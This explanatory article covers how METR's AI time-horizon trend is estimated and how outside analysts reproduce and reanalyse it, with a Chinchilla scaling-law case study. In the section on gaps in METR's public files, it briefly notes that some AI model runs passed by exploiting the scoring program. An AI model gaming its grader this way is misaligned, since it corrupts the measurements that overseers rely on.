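# Independent reanalysis of AI capability trend forecasts

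## How a capability trend forecast is made

In an independent reanalysis of an AI capability trend forecast, analysts who did not make the forecast repeat the calculation with the original data and code, then try other reasonable choices at each step to see whether the conclusion holds. To make such a forecast, researchers give a series of AI models the same tests and combine each model's results into a single score. They plot the scores against release dates, draw a line through the points, and extend it to forecast the date when scores will reach a level that matters to people, such as a month of human work.

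The best-known series of this kind comes from the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Its chart plots each AI model's *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

Wall Street investors and AI researchers closely study METR's time horizon chart, and OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for higher scores on it, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) credit the chart with helping to set off the campaign for slower AI development. The team behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, has called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Witkin disputes this in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark reveals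 almost nothing about whether such a future will come. Nguyen and Fithian point out that a time horizon is a statistical estimate, unlike the carbon dioxide readings behind climate charts, which are measured directly. Analysts produce the estimate by fitting a model to data, and another analyst can fit the same data differently.

### Tasks and human times

METR chose the time humans take on a task as its unit because scores on individual benchmarks can't show a long-term trend. AI models soon reach the top of any single benchmark, and scores on its harder successor are not comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that timing skilled people on every task puts tests of very different difficulty on one scale.

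*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) combined 170 tasks from three suites to produce the original series. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven problems in machine-learning research engineering, all rated at eight hours. The other 66 tasks, called software atomic actions (SWAA), are single steps that take people one to 30 seconds. METR wrote them to include tasks that AI models from before 2023 could pass. One of the shortest tasks, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. An eight-hour task is to make a Python program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster by writing code for graphics processors. A program scores every task.

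Where possible, METR measures the human time for a task by paying people, called *baseliners*, to attempt it while being timed. They are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of only the successful attempts, so successes of one hour and four hours give two hours, where an ordinary average would give two and a half. The geometric mean suits the later steps, which all use logarithms. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. On HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR estimated the time for the 21 tasks in the original suite that had no usable attempts.

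The suite has since changed twice. In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts these as 157 HCAST tasks, five RE-Bench tasks and the same 66 short actions. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the human times across the whole suite are based on a value supplied by an expert.

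Even so, the new suite soon ran short of hard tasks. Setting an upper limit on an AI model's ability requires tasks that it fails, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed few. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours, a span of nearly four doublings. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the 1.1 suite as nearly saturated. The next revision came on 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new capability evaluations. The revision added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans far longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays the information from MIT Technology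 Review.

### The curve for each AI model

To test an AI model, METR first puts it in a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools and feeds the results of its actions back to it. Kwa and colleagues ran each combination of model and scaffold about eight times on every task and marked each run as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a continuous scale, they counted a run as a success if it reached a threshold meant to represent human performance. They recorded the results in a table that every later step starts from. Each row covers one run and lists the AI model, the task, whether the run succeeded, and the task's human time.

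METR then fits a curve to each AI model's rows separately, by logistic regression:

log-odds of success = a − b · log2(human time)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so they are zero when the probability of success is 50%. The number a reflects how able the AI model is, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. At the 50% horizon the right-hand side is zero, so log2(human time) = a/b, and the horizon is 2^(a/b).

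Tasks come in families of similar tasks, on which an AI model tends to succeed or fail together. At this point, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so sixteen close variants of one problem count as much as four independent tasks.

Suppose an AI model has b = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. Then a = 0.6 × log2(60), or about 3.54. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Setting 3.54 − 0.6 · log2(t) equal to 1.386 gives log2(t) ≈ 3.6, so the 80% horizon, t, is about 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. The ratio between the two horizons, 2^(1.386/b), depends only on b. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to values of b between roughly 0.54 and 0.69.

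With b = 0.6 the curve is fairly flat, so success declines gradually as tasks get longer, with no abrupt cutoff. Each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of success by about 0.55, so the AI model in the example still has a 35% chance on a two-hour task and a 14% chance on an eight-hour one. Descriptions of the method sometimes leave out this gradual decline. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* introduces the score as the longest task an AI model can complete, although it describes the logistic curve correctly further down the page.

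METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which the organisation keeps updated, corrects other common misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long an AI agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

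Forecasts can also use scales other than human time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each AI model. It uses an item response model, a statistical model from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty together from the pattern of passes and failures. METR's curve is similar, but it bases a task's difficulty on how long the task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian explain that not relying on human times lets Epoch AI pool benchmarks on which nobody has timed a person, but makes the score harder to interpret. An ECI trend is measured in points per year, so a forecaster who wants a date for "a month of human work" also needs a way to convert points into work.

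### The trend line and the date

The second fit is a straight line through the logarithm of the horizon against release date. If h0 is the horizon on the line at some starting date, the horizon t days later is

h(t) = h0 · 2^(t/D)

where D is the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated D at 207 days for AI models released from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They obtained the interval by bootstrap: they drew task families at random with replacement, then tasks within the families, then runs within the tasks, refitted everything, and did this 10,000 times.

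The first fit does not use release dates, so the curves do not force the points onto a line. For this reason, Nguyen and Fithian, who criticise the curves, do not challenge the exponential growth.

Two points are enough to show the arithmetic. In the Time Horizon 1.1 results of January 2026, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) has a horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) one of 320 minutes. The later horizon is 5.33 times the earlier, which is log2(5.33) = 2.42 doublings. The releases lie 273 days apart, so the doubling time is 273/2.42, or about 113 days. (A March post by METR (2026) describes a later correction that lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.)

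A line drawn through two points leaves out the rest of the data. Using the full January data, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for AI models released since 2023, 89 days for those released since 2024, and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The last estimate uses the original scores for the oldest models. Changing only the starting year, from 2019 to 2024, more than halves the estimated doubling time.

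The estimates for individual models are also uncertain. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet stays at 60 minutes, the low end gives a doubling time of 182 days and the high end gives 76. This range overstates the uncertainty in the doubling time, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's estimated horizon at once. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the slope of the trend line is more certain than the horizon of any one model.

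To get a date, the forecaster picks a target horizon H and solves for t, which gives t = D · log2(H/h0). Kwa and colleagues chose 167 hours, one month of full-time work, partly because new employees become worth their pay after about that long. Their central date was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. A line fitted to the 2024–2025 AI models alone gave an earlier date, around 2027, but it used only seven models.

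Other forecasters reuse the series for their own targets. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends fitted lines to horizons of 8, 40, 167 and 2,000 hours (a workday, workweek, workmonth and workyear). The uncertainty bands around the dates when the lines reach each horizon come from resampling the AI models 10,000 times, so they leave out uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks. The paper describes the dates as an extrapolation, not a forecast of product replacement.

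That caution concerns the last step of a forecast, from the trend crossing a threshold to an event in the world. Fitting a curve cannot establish that step. A 167-hour horizon describes performance on tasks like METR's, which are self-contained and scored by machine. Whether an AI model that reaches it could do a month of an employee's work depends on how far results on such tasks carry over to ordinary jobs. Kwa and colleagues state that most of their uncertainty comes from this question and from possible changes in the trend, and that their interval covers neither. Many readers overlooked this caveat. Second Thoughts complains that people took the study as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years.

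### Level shifts and slope changes

Most disputes about the chart come down to what kind of error a critic has found. Suppose that every horizon is too long by the same factor k. The true line then lies lower by that factor and runs parallel to the published one, and the crossing date becomes

D · log2(H/h0) + D · log2(k)

This is a *level shift*. It delays the forecast by log2(k) doubling times, which does not depend on the target H, so the delay is the same for a target of a week as for a target of a year. The delay is one doubling time if k = 2 and 3.3 doubling times if k = 10.

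A *slope change* replaces the doubling time D with a different one, D′. This moves the forecast date by (D′ − D) · log2(H/h0), so the shift is larger when more doublings remain before the target.

The table applies both changes to the two-point line above, starting at 320 minutes in November 2025. The slope change keeps that starting point and uses 196 days, the figure for the whole series since 2019. The dates illustrate the arithmetic and are not predictions.

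| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling time 113 days | Same, all horizons halved (k = 2) | Same, all horizons cut tenfold (k = 10) | Doubling time 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 2.9 | October 2026 | February 2027 | October 2027 | June 2027 |
| 167 hours | 5.0 | June 2027 | September 2027 | June 2028 | July 2028 |
| 2,000 hours | 8.6 | July 2028 | November 2028 | July 2029 | June 2030 |

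Halving every published horizon delays the forecast date by 113 days in each row, and cutting every horizon tenfold delays it by 375 days. The slower doubling time delays it by 241 days at the 40-hour target, 412 days at 167 hours and 710 days at 2,000 hours. For targets above about 120 hours, the slower doubling time causes a longer delay than a tenfold overestimate of every published horizon would.

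This is why METR could concede that its measurements might be far off and still stand by the forecast. Kwa and colleagues write that even if their absolute figures were off by a factor of ten, the trend would bring AI agents capable of tasks lasting days or weeks in under a decade. At their doubling time, a tenfold error shifts the forecast by 688 days, a little under two years. An error that large is plausible. When they timed people on real software fixes from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained it. If the same ratio held for every task in the suite, measuring against maintainers would move the forecast date 16 to 28 months later. That delay would matter much more to anyone planning around 2027 than to anyone asking whether such AI will exist by 2040.

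The argument fails when an error depends on the length of the task or the age of the AI model, because such an error changes the slope of the line. For example, when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, they found a doubling time of around 70 days, against 143 days for 2024 AI models on METR's own tasks. They suspect the difference comes from the human times, which for this benchmark are annotators' estimates. The annotators seem to have underestimated how long the easiest fixes take. That would shorten the horizons of weak, early AI models more than those of strong, recent ones, and so steepen the line.

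METR's change of task suite in January 2026 had a similar effect. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. These changes made the trend steeper, reducing the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR calls this 20% more rapid progress, but 20% is the fall in the doubling time; the growth rate rose by 26%. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It did not set out to change the slope, and the re-estimated horizons mostly stayed within their earlier intervals.

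### Reproduction, reanalysis and replication

Authors loosely use three terms for what an outside analyst can do with this material. One of them, *reproduction*, means running the original analysis on the original data to check whether it gives the published number. METR makes this possible by publishing its code and data. The analyst must first decide which number to reproduce. For the original task suite, the paper gives a doubling time of 207 days, while METR's January 2026 table gives 196, from a series that by then included newer AI models. The paper also has small inconsistencies. It gives 170 tasks in one place and 169 in another, and its range of dates for when AI models cross the 167-hour mark ends in mid-2031 in the introduction but in mid-2030 in the discussion.

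*Reanalysis* means analysing the same data again with different defensible choices. Nguyen and Fithian, for example, fit a flexible curve instead of assuming that difficulty for an AI model rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. *Replication* means testing the same claim on newly collected data. Time Horizon 1.1 is a partial replication, because METR made new runs of AI models and added 73 tasks but kept most of the old ones. Papers use these terms differently. Nguyen and Fithian write that they "replicate" an earlier finding about METR's curves when they obtain it again from METR's data, which is closer to a reproduction under the definitions given here.

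A successful reproduction rules out errors in the calculation. A reanalysis can show whether a result depends on one analytic choice or holds under many, but if the tasks themselves are unrepresentative, every refit has the same problem. Testing for that requires new tasks and timing new people on them. The original study required 2,529 hours of human attempts, which is probably why outside analysts have mostly worked from METR's own files.

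## Planning the reanalysis and reproducing the published number

Before producing any new result, an analyst should decide which claim to test, how large a change would matter, which version of METR's data to use and which analysis choices to vary. An analyst who starts fitting without making these decisions will soon have dozens of doubling times and no agreed way to judge them, and will be tempted to report the most striking one. The analyst should also be able to reproduce the published number before offering a different one.

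### The claim under test

The claim can be a score, a slope or a date. In METR's January 2026 results, the score for Claude Opus 4.5 is a time horizon of 320 minutes, the slope since 2023 is one doubling every 131 days, and extending the trend line gives a date for any target. A critic can refute one of these without refuting the others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time held up but the individual horizons did not.

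How large a change matters depends on who is using the forecast. Suppose a reader would change plans if the date for a 167-hour horizon moved by a year. That horizon is 4.97 doublings from the starting point of 320 minutes, so delaying it by a year would require the doubling time to rise by 365/4.97, or 73 days, from 131 to 204 days. The same delay would result if every horizon were too long by a factor of 2^(365/131), or 6.9. Cutting every horizon by 30% would be a serious correction to the scores, but it would delay the date by only 67 days.

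A second way to judge the size of a discrepancy is to compare it with the ordinary variation between test runs. When METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, it reran five AI models on the original tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while the other three moved by between 5% and 17%. If a reanalysis changes one model's horizon by a third, that change is no bigger than one METR got by switching software.

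Checking whether a new estimate falls inside the original confidence interval, as analysts often do, is too lenient when both estimates use the same data. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, describes how the estimate would vary with an entirely new draw of tasks. Two fits to the same data share the same draw, so a 15-day gap between them comes from the analyst's choices, even if both estimates lie well inside the interval. A better check is to resample the data many times, apply both fits to each sample, and see how much the difference between them varies.

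### Fixing the version and matching the number

Claude Opus 4.5 has had several 50% horizon estimates. METR first published 289 minutes. The rerun in Inspect gave 270 minutes, and the larger Time Horizon 1.1 suite gave 320. According to the update log on its tracker, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted coefficients from becoming too large, on 3 March 2026. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The revision that Kinniment and colleagues presented in November changed the suite again.

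The same release name can refer to different data sets. Time Horizon 1.1 covered 14 AI models in January 2026, and Nguyen and Fithian later analysed 26 models on the same 228 tasks. An analyst therefore needs to record the download date and the repository's version identifier, and keep a copy of the files.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) has directed readers to METR's analysis code since an early version. The first step is to run that code unchanged. The second is to write new code for the same method and compare the results with METR's unrounded figures, such as the doubling time of 130.8 days since 2023. If the new code gives 137 days, the analyst should find the cause before going further. It may be the weights on task families, the regularisation, the release dates or the list of AI models. The new runs alone are not enough to reproduce the doubling time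 of 196.5 days for the whole series since 2019, because that figure also relies on the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

Reproducing the published number tests the analyst's code as well as METR's. ErnestScribbler discloses that AI wrote practically all the code for the reanalysis, and matching a known result is an easy way to check such code. Writing separate code matters because rerunning someone else's program repeats its errors. Anyone who ran METR's code before March 2026 would presumably have reproduced the regularisation mistake along with the horizons.

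Nguyen and Fithian open their paper with METR's chart, which they recomputed from the public data. They explain in a footnote that they gave every AI model's curve the same slope, as Alex Barry had tried in a research note for METR. This makes their chart a mild reanalysis, so its horizons may not exactly match the published ones.

### What METR's public data hold and lack

The repository contains data for both the original suite and Time Horizon 1.1. For each run, the table gives the outcome, the task's human time and the task's family. The newer suite has 79 families. The "human_source" field marks each human time as a baseline or an estimate. An outsider can use these columns to change the curve, reweight the families, leave out any AI model, start the trend in a different year or drop every task with an estimated time.

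Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the trend line, notes that the public data omit individual baseliners' times and give only the geometric mean of the successful attempts, typically two or three per HCAST task. Suppose two people finish one task in one hour and four hours, and two others finish a second task in 115 and 125 minutes. Both tasks appear in the table as two hours, although the first time is far less certain. Analysts cannot give each task its own margin of error, so they usually treat the human times as exact, which makes the final intervals too narrow. They could assume some spread instead, but Moss warns that with one number per task the result would mostly reflect the assumption.

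For the same reason, outsiders cannot test METR's choice of average. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) estimates that ordinary averages would raise the human times by about 25%. If the times for every task rose by that much, the trend line would shift up by the equivalent of 42 days, at a doubling time of 131 days, and its slope would stay the same. But if people's times vary more on long tasks than on short ones, the times for long tasks would rise more and the slope would change. Outsiders would need the individual times to tell which is the case.

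Analysts would also need to know which person attempted which task. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger baseliners may have worked on the harder tasks. If so, they would have finished those tasks faster than a typical baseliner, and METR would have understated how long hard tasks take humans relative to easy ones. That could change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

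Since the table has only one human time per task, outsiders also cannot compare an expert's estimate with a measured time for the same task. They can drop the estimated tasks and refit, but few long tasks remain. Among tasks of eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for six of 14 in the original suite and five of 31 in Time Horizon 1.1. This check is therefore weakest at the task lengths that matter most for the newest AI models.

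METR's public files have other gaps. METR keeps some tasks private, so an outsider cannot run a new AI model on the full suite. Its reviewers also look for runs in which an AI model passed by exploiting the scoring program, and they rescore some of them. An outsider cannot check those judgments from a column of successes and failures. METR also warns that its list of AI models is not a complete record of the most capable ones. Its tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent releases without a horizon, so nobody can calculate from the public files how they would have moved the trend.

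### Rebuilding missing data: the Chinchilla case

Analysts of an influential 2022 result faced a much larger gap than these. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger language model and more training text. They trained over 400 language models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They then trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on about 20 tokens (fragments of text) per parameter.

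They used three methods to reach this conclusion. The third was to fit an equation for the loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D. For a compute budget C, the loss is lowest when N is proportional to C^a and D to C^(1−a), where a = β/(α + β). If a is 0.5, N and D grow at the same rate as the budget increases.

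In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) wanted to check this fit but did not have the data, so they rebuilt it from a chart in the original paper. They converted the chart to a format that stores each point as a separate object, then read each language model's size and training compute from its point's position and its loss from the point's colour. The colour scale had only 256 shades, which limited the precision of the losses to about 0.01. The axis for model size had no tick marks, so they assumed that each label was centred on its value. They recovered 245 points and left out five, which came from models trained on very little data for their size. Keeping those five did not change their main conclusions.

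They then fitted the same equation by the same method and got different constants:

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the new value |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293.23 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| a | 0.454 | 0.5126 | 0.02 |

The fivefold rise in B is the most noticeable change, but B is so uncertain that the rise is not statistically significant on its own, while the changes in E and β are significant. With the old value of a, the best number of tokens per parameter rises by 24% for each tenfold increase in compute. With the new value, it falls by 6%, which is within the margin of error of no change.

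The rebuilt sample was missing many runs, so its constants could have differed from the published ones by chance. To test this, Besiroglu and colleagues drew 4,000 bootstrap samples from their points and refitted each one. If the published constants had been the best fit to the full data, and the rebuilt points had been a random subset of it, the probability of so large a difference would have been below 10^-48.

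The original confidence intervals were also implausible. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for a, while Besiroglu and colleagues' 80% interval was about fifty times wider. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval as narrow as the original would have required around 600,000 training runs. The published ranges were also inconsistent with each other. The range for 1 − a was 0.542 to 0.543, and the two exponents must add up to one, but even the upper ends of their ranges add up to only 0.998.

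After the first version of the critique appeared, it became clear that rounding was one cause of the misfit. Hoffmann and colleagues had printed β as 0.28, while a comment in the paper's source file gave 0.2849. For a language model trained on 100 billion tokens, this rounding raises the data term of the equation by 13%. Using the unrounded constants removed most of the misfit, though a significant part remained.

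One of the original lead authors explained the rest. The team's program had averaged the errors over the data points when it should have added them. Averaging made each improvement in the fit look hundreds of times smaller, so the optimiser, the routine that searches for the best constants, stopped too early. This happened in every bootstrap sample, so the constants barely moved from their starting values. They therefore varied little between samples, which made the intervals far too narrow.

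The correction strengthened the paper's main conclusion. The original equation implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the team's other two methods and the way it had trained Chinchilla. The corrected equation gives about 20, which agrees with them, but it leaves a range of 4 to 40 for training runs of 10^26 operations or more. The critics could tell from the rebuilt data that something was wrong with the fit, but they could not have identified the averaging error that way and learned about it from the original team.

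Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper differ from those a standard formula gives for all 50 language models it lists, by up to 15.2%. They refitted the equation with three versions of the counts, using Besiroglu and colleagues' code, and each time the recommended ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. When they deliberately multiplied all the counts by the same number, the ratio changed but stayed constant across compute budgets. When they instead added an error that grew or shrank with the size of the language model, the ratio drifted as budgets grew. These two effects correspond to a level shift and a slope change in METR's trend.

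In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four data sets, including the rebuilt Chinchilla points, and searched for other constants that fitted at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When extended to 300 times the largest training budget in the data, these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set, in the compute they implied for the same loss. Part of that spread came from imperfect optimisation, but in an artificial example two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75. Reproducing a published best fit therefore does not show that the data rule out very different forecasts.

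### Listing the choices before fitting

A choice is defensible if a competent analyst could justify it without knowing what result it gives. Even a short list of defensible choices produces many fits. Three data sets (the original suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and METR's combined series with old horizons for the earliest AI models), three curves (a separate slope for each AI model, a shared slope, and a flexible curve) and four start dates (2019, 2023, 2024 and 2025) give 36 fits. Nguyen and Fithian use three ways of weighting task families, which would raise the total to 108. Running each fit with and without the estimated tasks would double that to 216. An analyst who reports only one of these could easily choose the result they prefer, perhaps without noticing.

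In a *multiverse analysis*, the analyst runs every defensible combination and reports all the results. METR's January release contains a small one, with two versions of the suite and three start dates. The entries are doubling times in days:

| Task suite | From 2019 | From 2023 | From 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 195.8 | 165.3 | 108.9 |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 196.5 (with old horizons before 2023) | 130.8 | 88.6 |

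Changing the suite shortens the doubling time by about a fifth for the two later start dates and makes no real difference for the 2019 start. Moving the start date from 2019 to 2024 shortens it by 44% on the original suite and 55% on the new one. For the 167-hour target, switching between the longest and shortest doubling times in the table changes the forecast date by about 18 months. A critic of the forecast should therefore focus more on the start date than on the choice between these two suites.

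The share of fits that support a conclusion is not the probability that it is true. For example, some of the 36 fits above are duplicates. Time Horizon 1.1 has no AI models from before 2023, so starting it in 2019 changes nothing, and the combined series is identical to it from 2023 onwards. That leaves 24 distinct fits, and counting all 36 would give extra weight to the newer suite.

*Preregistration* also limits the analyst's freedom. Before fitting, the analyst deposits a dated plan that names the claim, the data version, the main fit and the result that would count against the claim. The analyst can still explore further, but readers can tell that work apart from the planned test. Because everyone has already seen METR's chart, a plan is more convincing if the analyst writes it before METR releases new results and then applies it to them. Nguyen and Fithian instead fit their curves on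 four-fifths of the task families and score the predictions on the remaining fifth. This guards against overfitting, but an analyst could still choose which question to report after seeing the answers.

Many-analyst studies measure how much such choices matter. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams, with 61 analysts, the same records of football players and referees and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams chose their own methods, commented on one another's plans and could revise their methods before submitting a final answer. Their estimates ranged from an odds ratio of 0.89, meaning slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, meaning nearly three times the odds, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect. The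 teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, and neither their expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the spread in estimates.

The football study is a good reason not to treat any single reanalysis as final, including one that agrees with METR. It doesn't show how much 29 teams' estimates of METR's doubling time would differ, and the doubling time is a simpler quantity than the effect of skin tone on refereeing. The existing reanalyses of METR's data can't replace a study in which many teams estimate the doubling time, because they mostly address different questions.

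### Degrees of independence

An analyst who has no contact with the original authors is free of their influence but more likely to misread their work. Public comments can correct such misreadings, as they did for Moss's reanalysis. Moss thought METR's repository lacked the older results until a METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 were in the folder for the original suite. Moss then refitted the trend with those data. METR staff also disputed Moss's description of how they calculate the 80% horizon, and Moss conceded that it was wrong. The opening summary of Moss's post still contains that description, so a reader who skips the comments will miss the correction.

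Exchanging comments on a draft with the original authors can catch mistakes before anyone relies on them. But the authors may talk the analyst out of a valid objection, or the analyst may soften it to stay on good terms. Readers can better judge whether this happened if the analyst discloses who commented and which results changed.

An analyst paid by the organization that published the original analysis knows more but has a clearer conflict of interest. A statistician who does some work with METR explained the "human_source" field to Moss. He suspected that their 80% horizons disagreed because he had treated measured and estimated human times separately in his own analysis, while Moss had pooled them. Paid analysts can still produce results that count against their client's method. Barry's shared-slope curve predicted held-out results better than METR's standard one, and Nguyen and Fithian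 confirmed this from outside METR. The greater danger may be that readers never see some of the work, if the client decides which questions to pay for and which answers to publish.

Invited access lets outsiders examine data that a company would not publish, but the company sets the terms. When METR examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026, Anthropic kept the right to redact the report and, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Readers of such a report cannot repeat the calculation, so they have to rely on the analysts' judgement.

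## Checking the human times and the choice of tasks

Reproducing METR's number does not test its inputs, which are the list of tasks and the times humans take to complete them. An analyst checking these inputs needs to know how large each error might be and whether it grows with task length or the AI model's release date. An error that grows with neither does not change the doubling time.

### Errors in the human times

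METR typically had about four people attempt each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian, and averaged only the successful times. ErnestScribbler's figures imply that one skilled person's time on a task typically differs from the average by a factor of about 2.3. With n successes, the error in the geometric mean shrinks to a factor of 2.3^(1/√n), which is about 1.8 for two people and 1.6 for three. So a task that METR lists at two hours, based on three successes, could easily be a 75-minute task or a three-hour one. These errors fall in both directions and mostly cancel over a hundred or more tasks.

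Dropping the failed attempts always makes tasks look shorter, so the errors don't cancel. Suppose three people attempt a task. Two finish, after one hour and four hours, and the third gives up after eight. METR's rule takes the geometric mean of the successes, √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. The third person would have needed more than eight hours, so counting that attempt as exactly eight gives a lower bound of (1 × 4 × 8)^(1/3), or about 3.2 hours. An analyst can instead fit a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) to the three attempts, treating the last as known only to exceed eight hours. That gives about four hours, twice METR's figure.

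Using the quitting time for a failed attempt works only when people quit late. If the third person had given up after 30 minutes, the same formula would give 1.3 hours. That is less than the average of the successes, even though a failure does not suggest that the task is easy. Some people also fail because they lack a skill the task needs, and more time would not have helped them.

abstractapplic (2025), in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, points out that METR let baseliners drop tasks on which they were stuck and mostly stopped them at eight hours. With such a cutoff, a task that takes people anywhere from one to ten hours gets about the same human time as one that takes them from one to 100 hours. If people's times spread evenly over those ranges, the successes average 4.0 hours on both tasks, while the true geometric means are 4.8 and 39 hours. Only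 the success rates, 78% and 7%, would reveal the difference, and METR's average does not use them.

Nobody completed abstractapplic's own task, so METR had to estimate the human time and relied mainly on the hours that a tester reported. METR had required abstractapplic to recruit this tester, and both of them earned more if the number of hours was higher. abstractapplic trusts the tester but not the arrangement, and notes that METR's data list 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 for the hard one.

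Expert estimates of human times may be poor in general. Barry, the statistician who tried the shared-slope curve for METR, recalls someone telling him that for some tasks with both an estimate and measured times, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three. If this second-hand recollection is right, and the errors follow a lognormal distribution with no overall bias, one standard deviation is a factor of 3.7, and one estimate in ten is off by more than a factor of 8.

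Even so, the trend barely changed when abstractapplic dropped every estimated task and refitted it. It still reached month-long tasks before 2030, or before 2028 when fitted only to the AI models since GPT-4o. This is probably because AI models in early 2025 failed nearly all the estimated tasks. For an AI model with a one-hour horizon and b = 0.6, the curve predicts a 12% chance of success on a ten-hour task and 8% on an 18-hour task, so failure is about equally likely whichever human time is correct. For an AI model with a 12-hour horizon, the predictions are 54% and 41%, so the same error in the human time changes the prediction about three times as much.

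abstractapplic warned that the estimates might not stay harmless for the next year's AI agents. By February 2026 METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that she does not take that number literally, partly because the long tasks are few and more often have guessed human times. She works at METR. METR itself changed the human times of 26 tasks when it released Time Horizon 1.1, and redefined half of those tasks as well.

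Errors in the measured and estimated times could also combine to distort the slope. The measured tasks tend to be easier than the estimated ones. Dropping failed attempts makes their times too short, while the estimates for the harder tasks may be too long. As AI models progress from the measured tasks to the estimated ones, their horizons would then rise faster than their abilities.

The last source of error is that different people attempted different tasks. Suppose the people who did the eight-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who did the one-minute tasks, and that the gap grew steadily in between. An eight-hour task is 480 times as long as a one-minute task, which is 8.9 doublings. If equally skilled people had done both, the range would span 9.9 doublings. The trend would be 11% steeper, and a doubling time of 131 days would fall to 118. METR would therefore have understated the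 speed of progress, or overstated it if slower people had done the long tasks.

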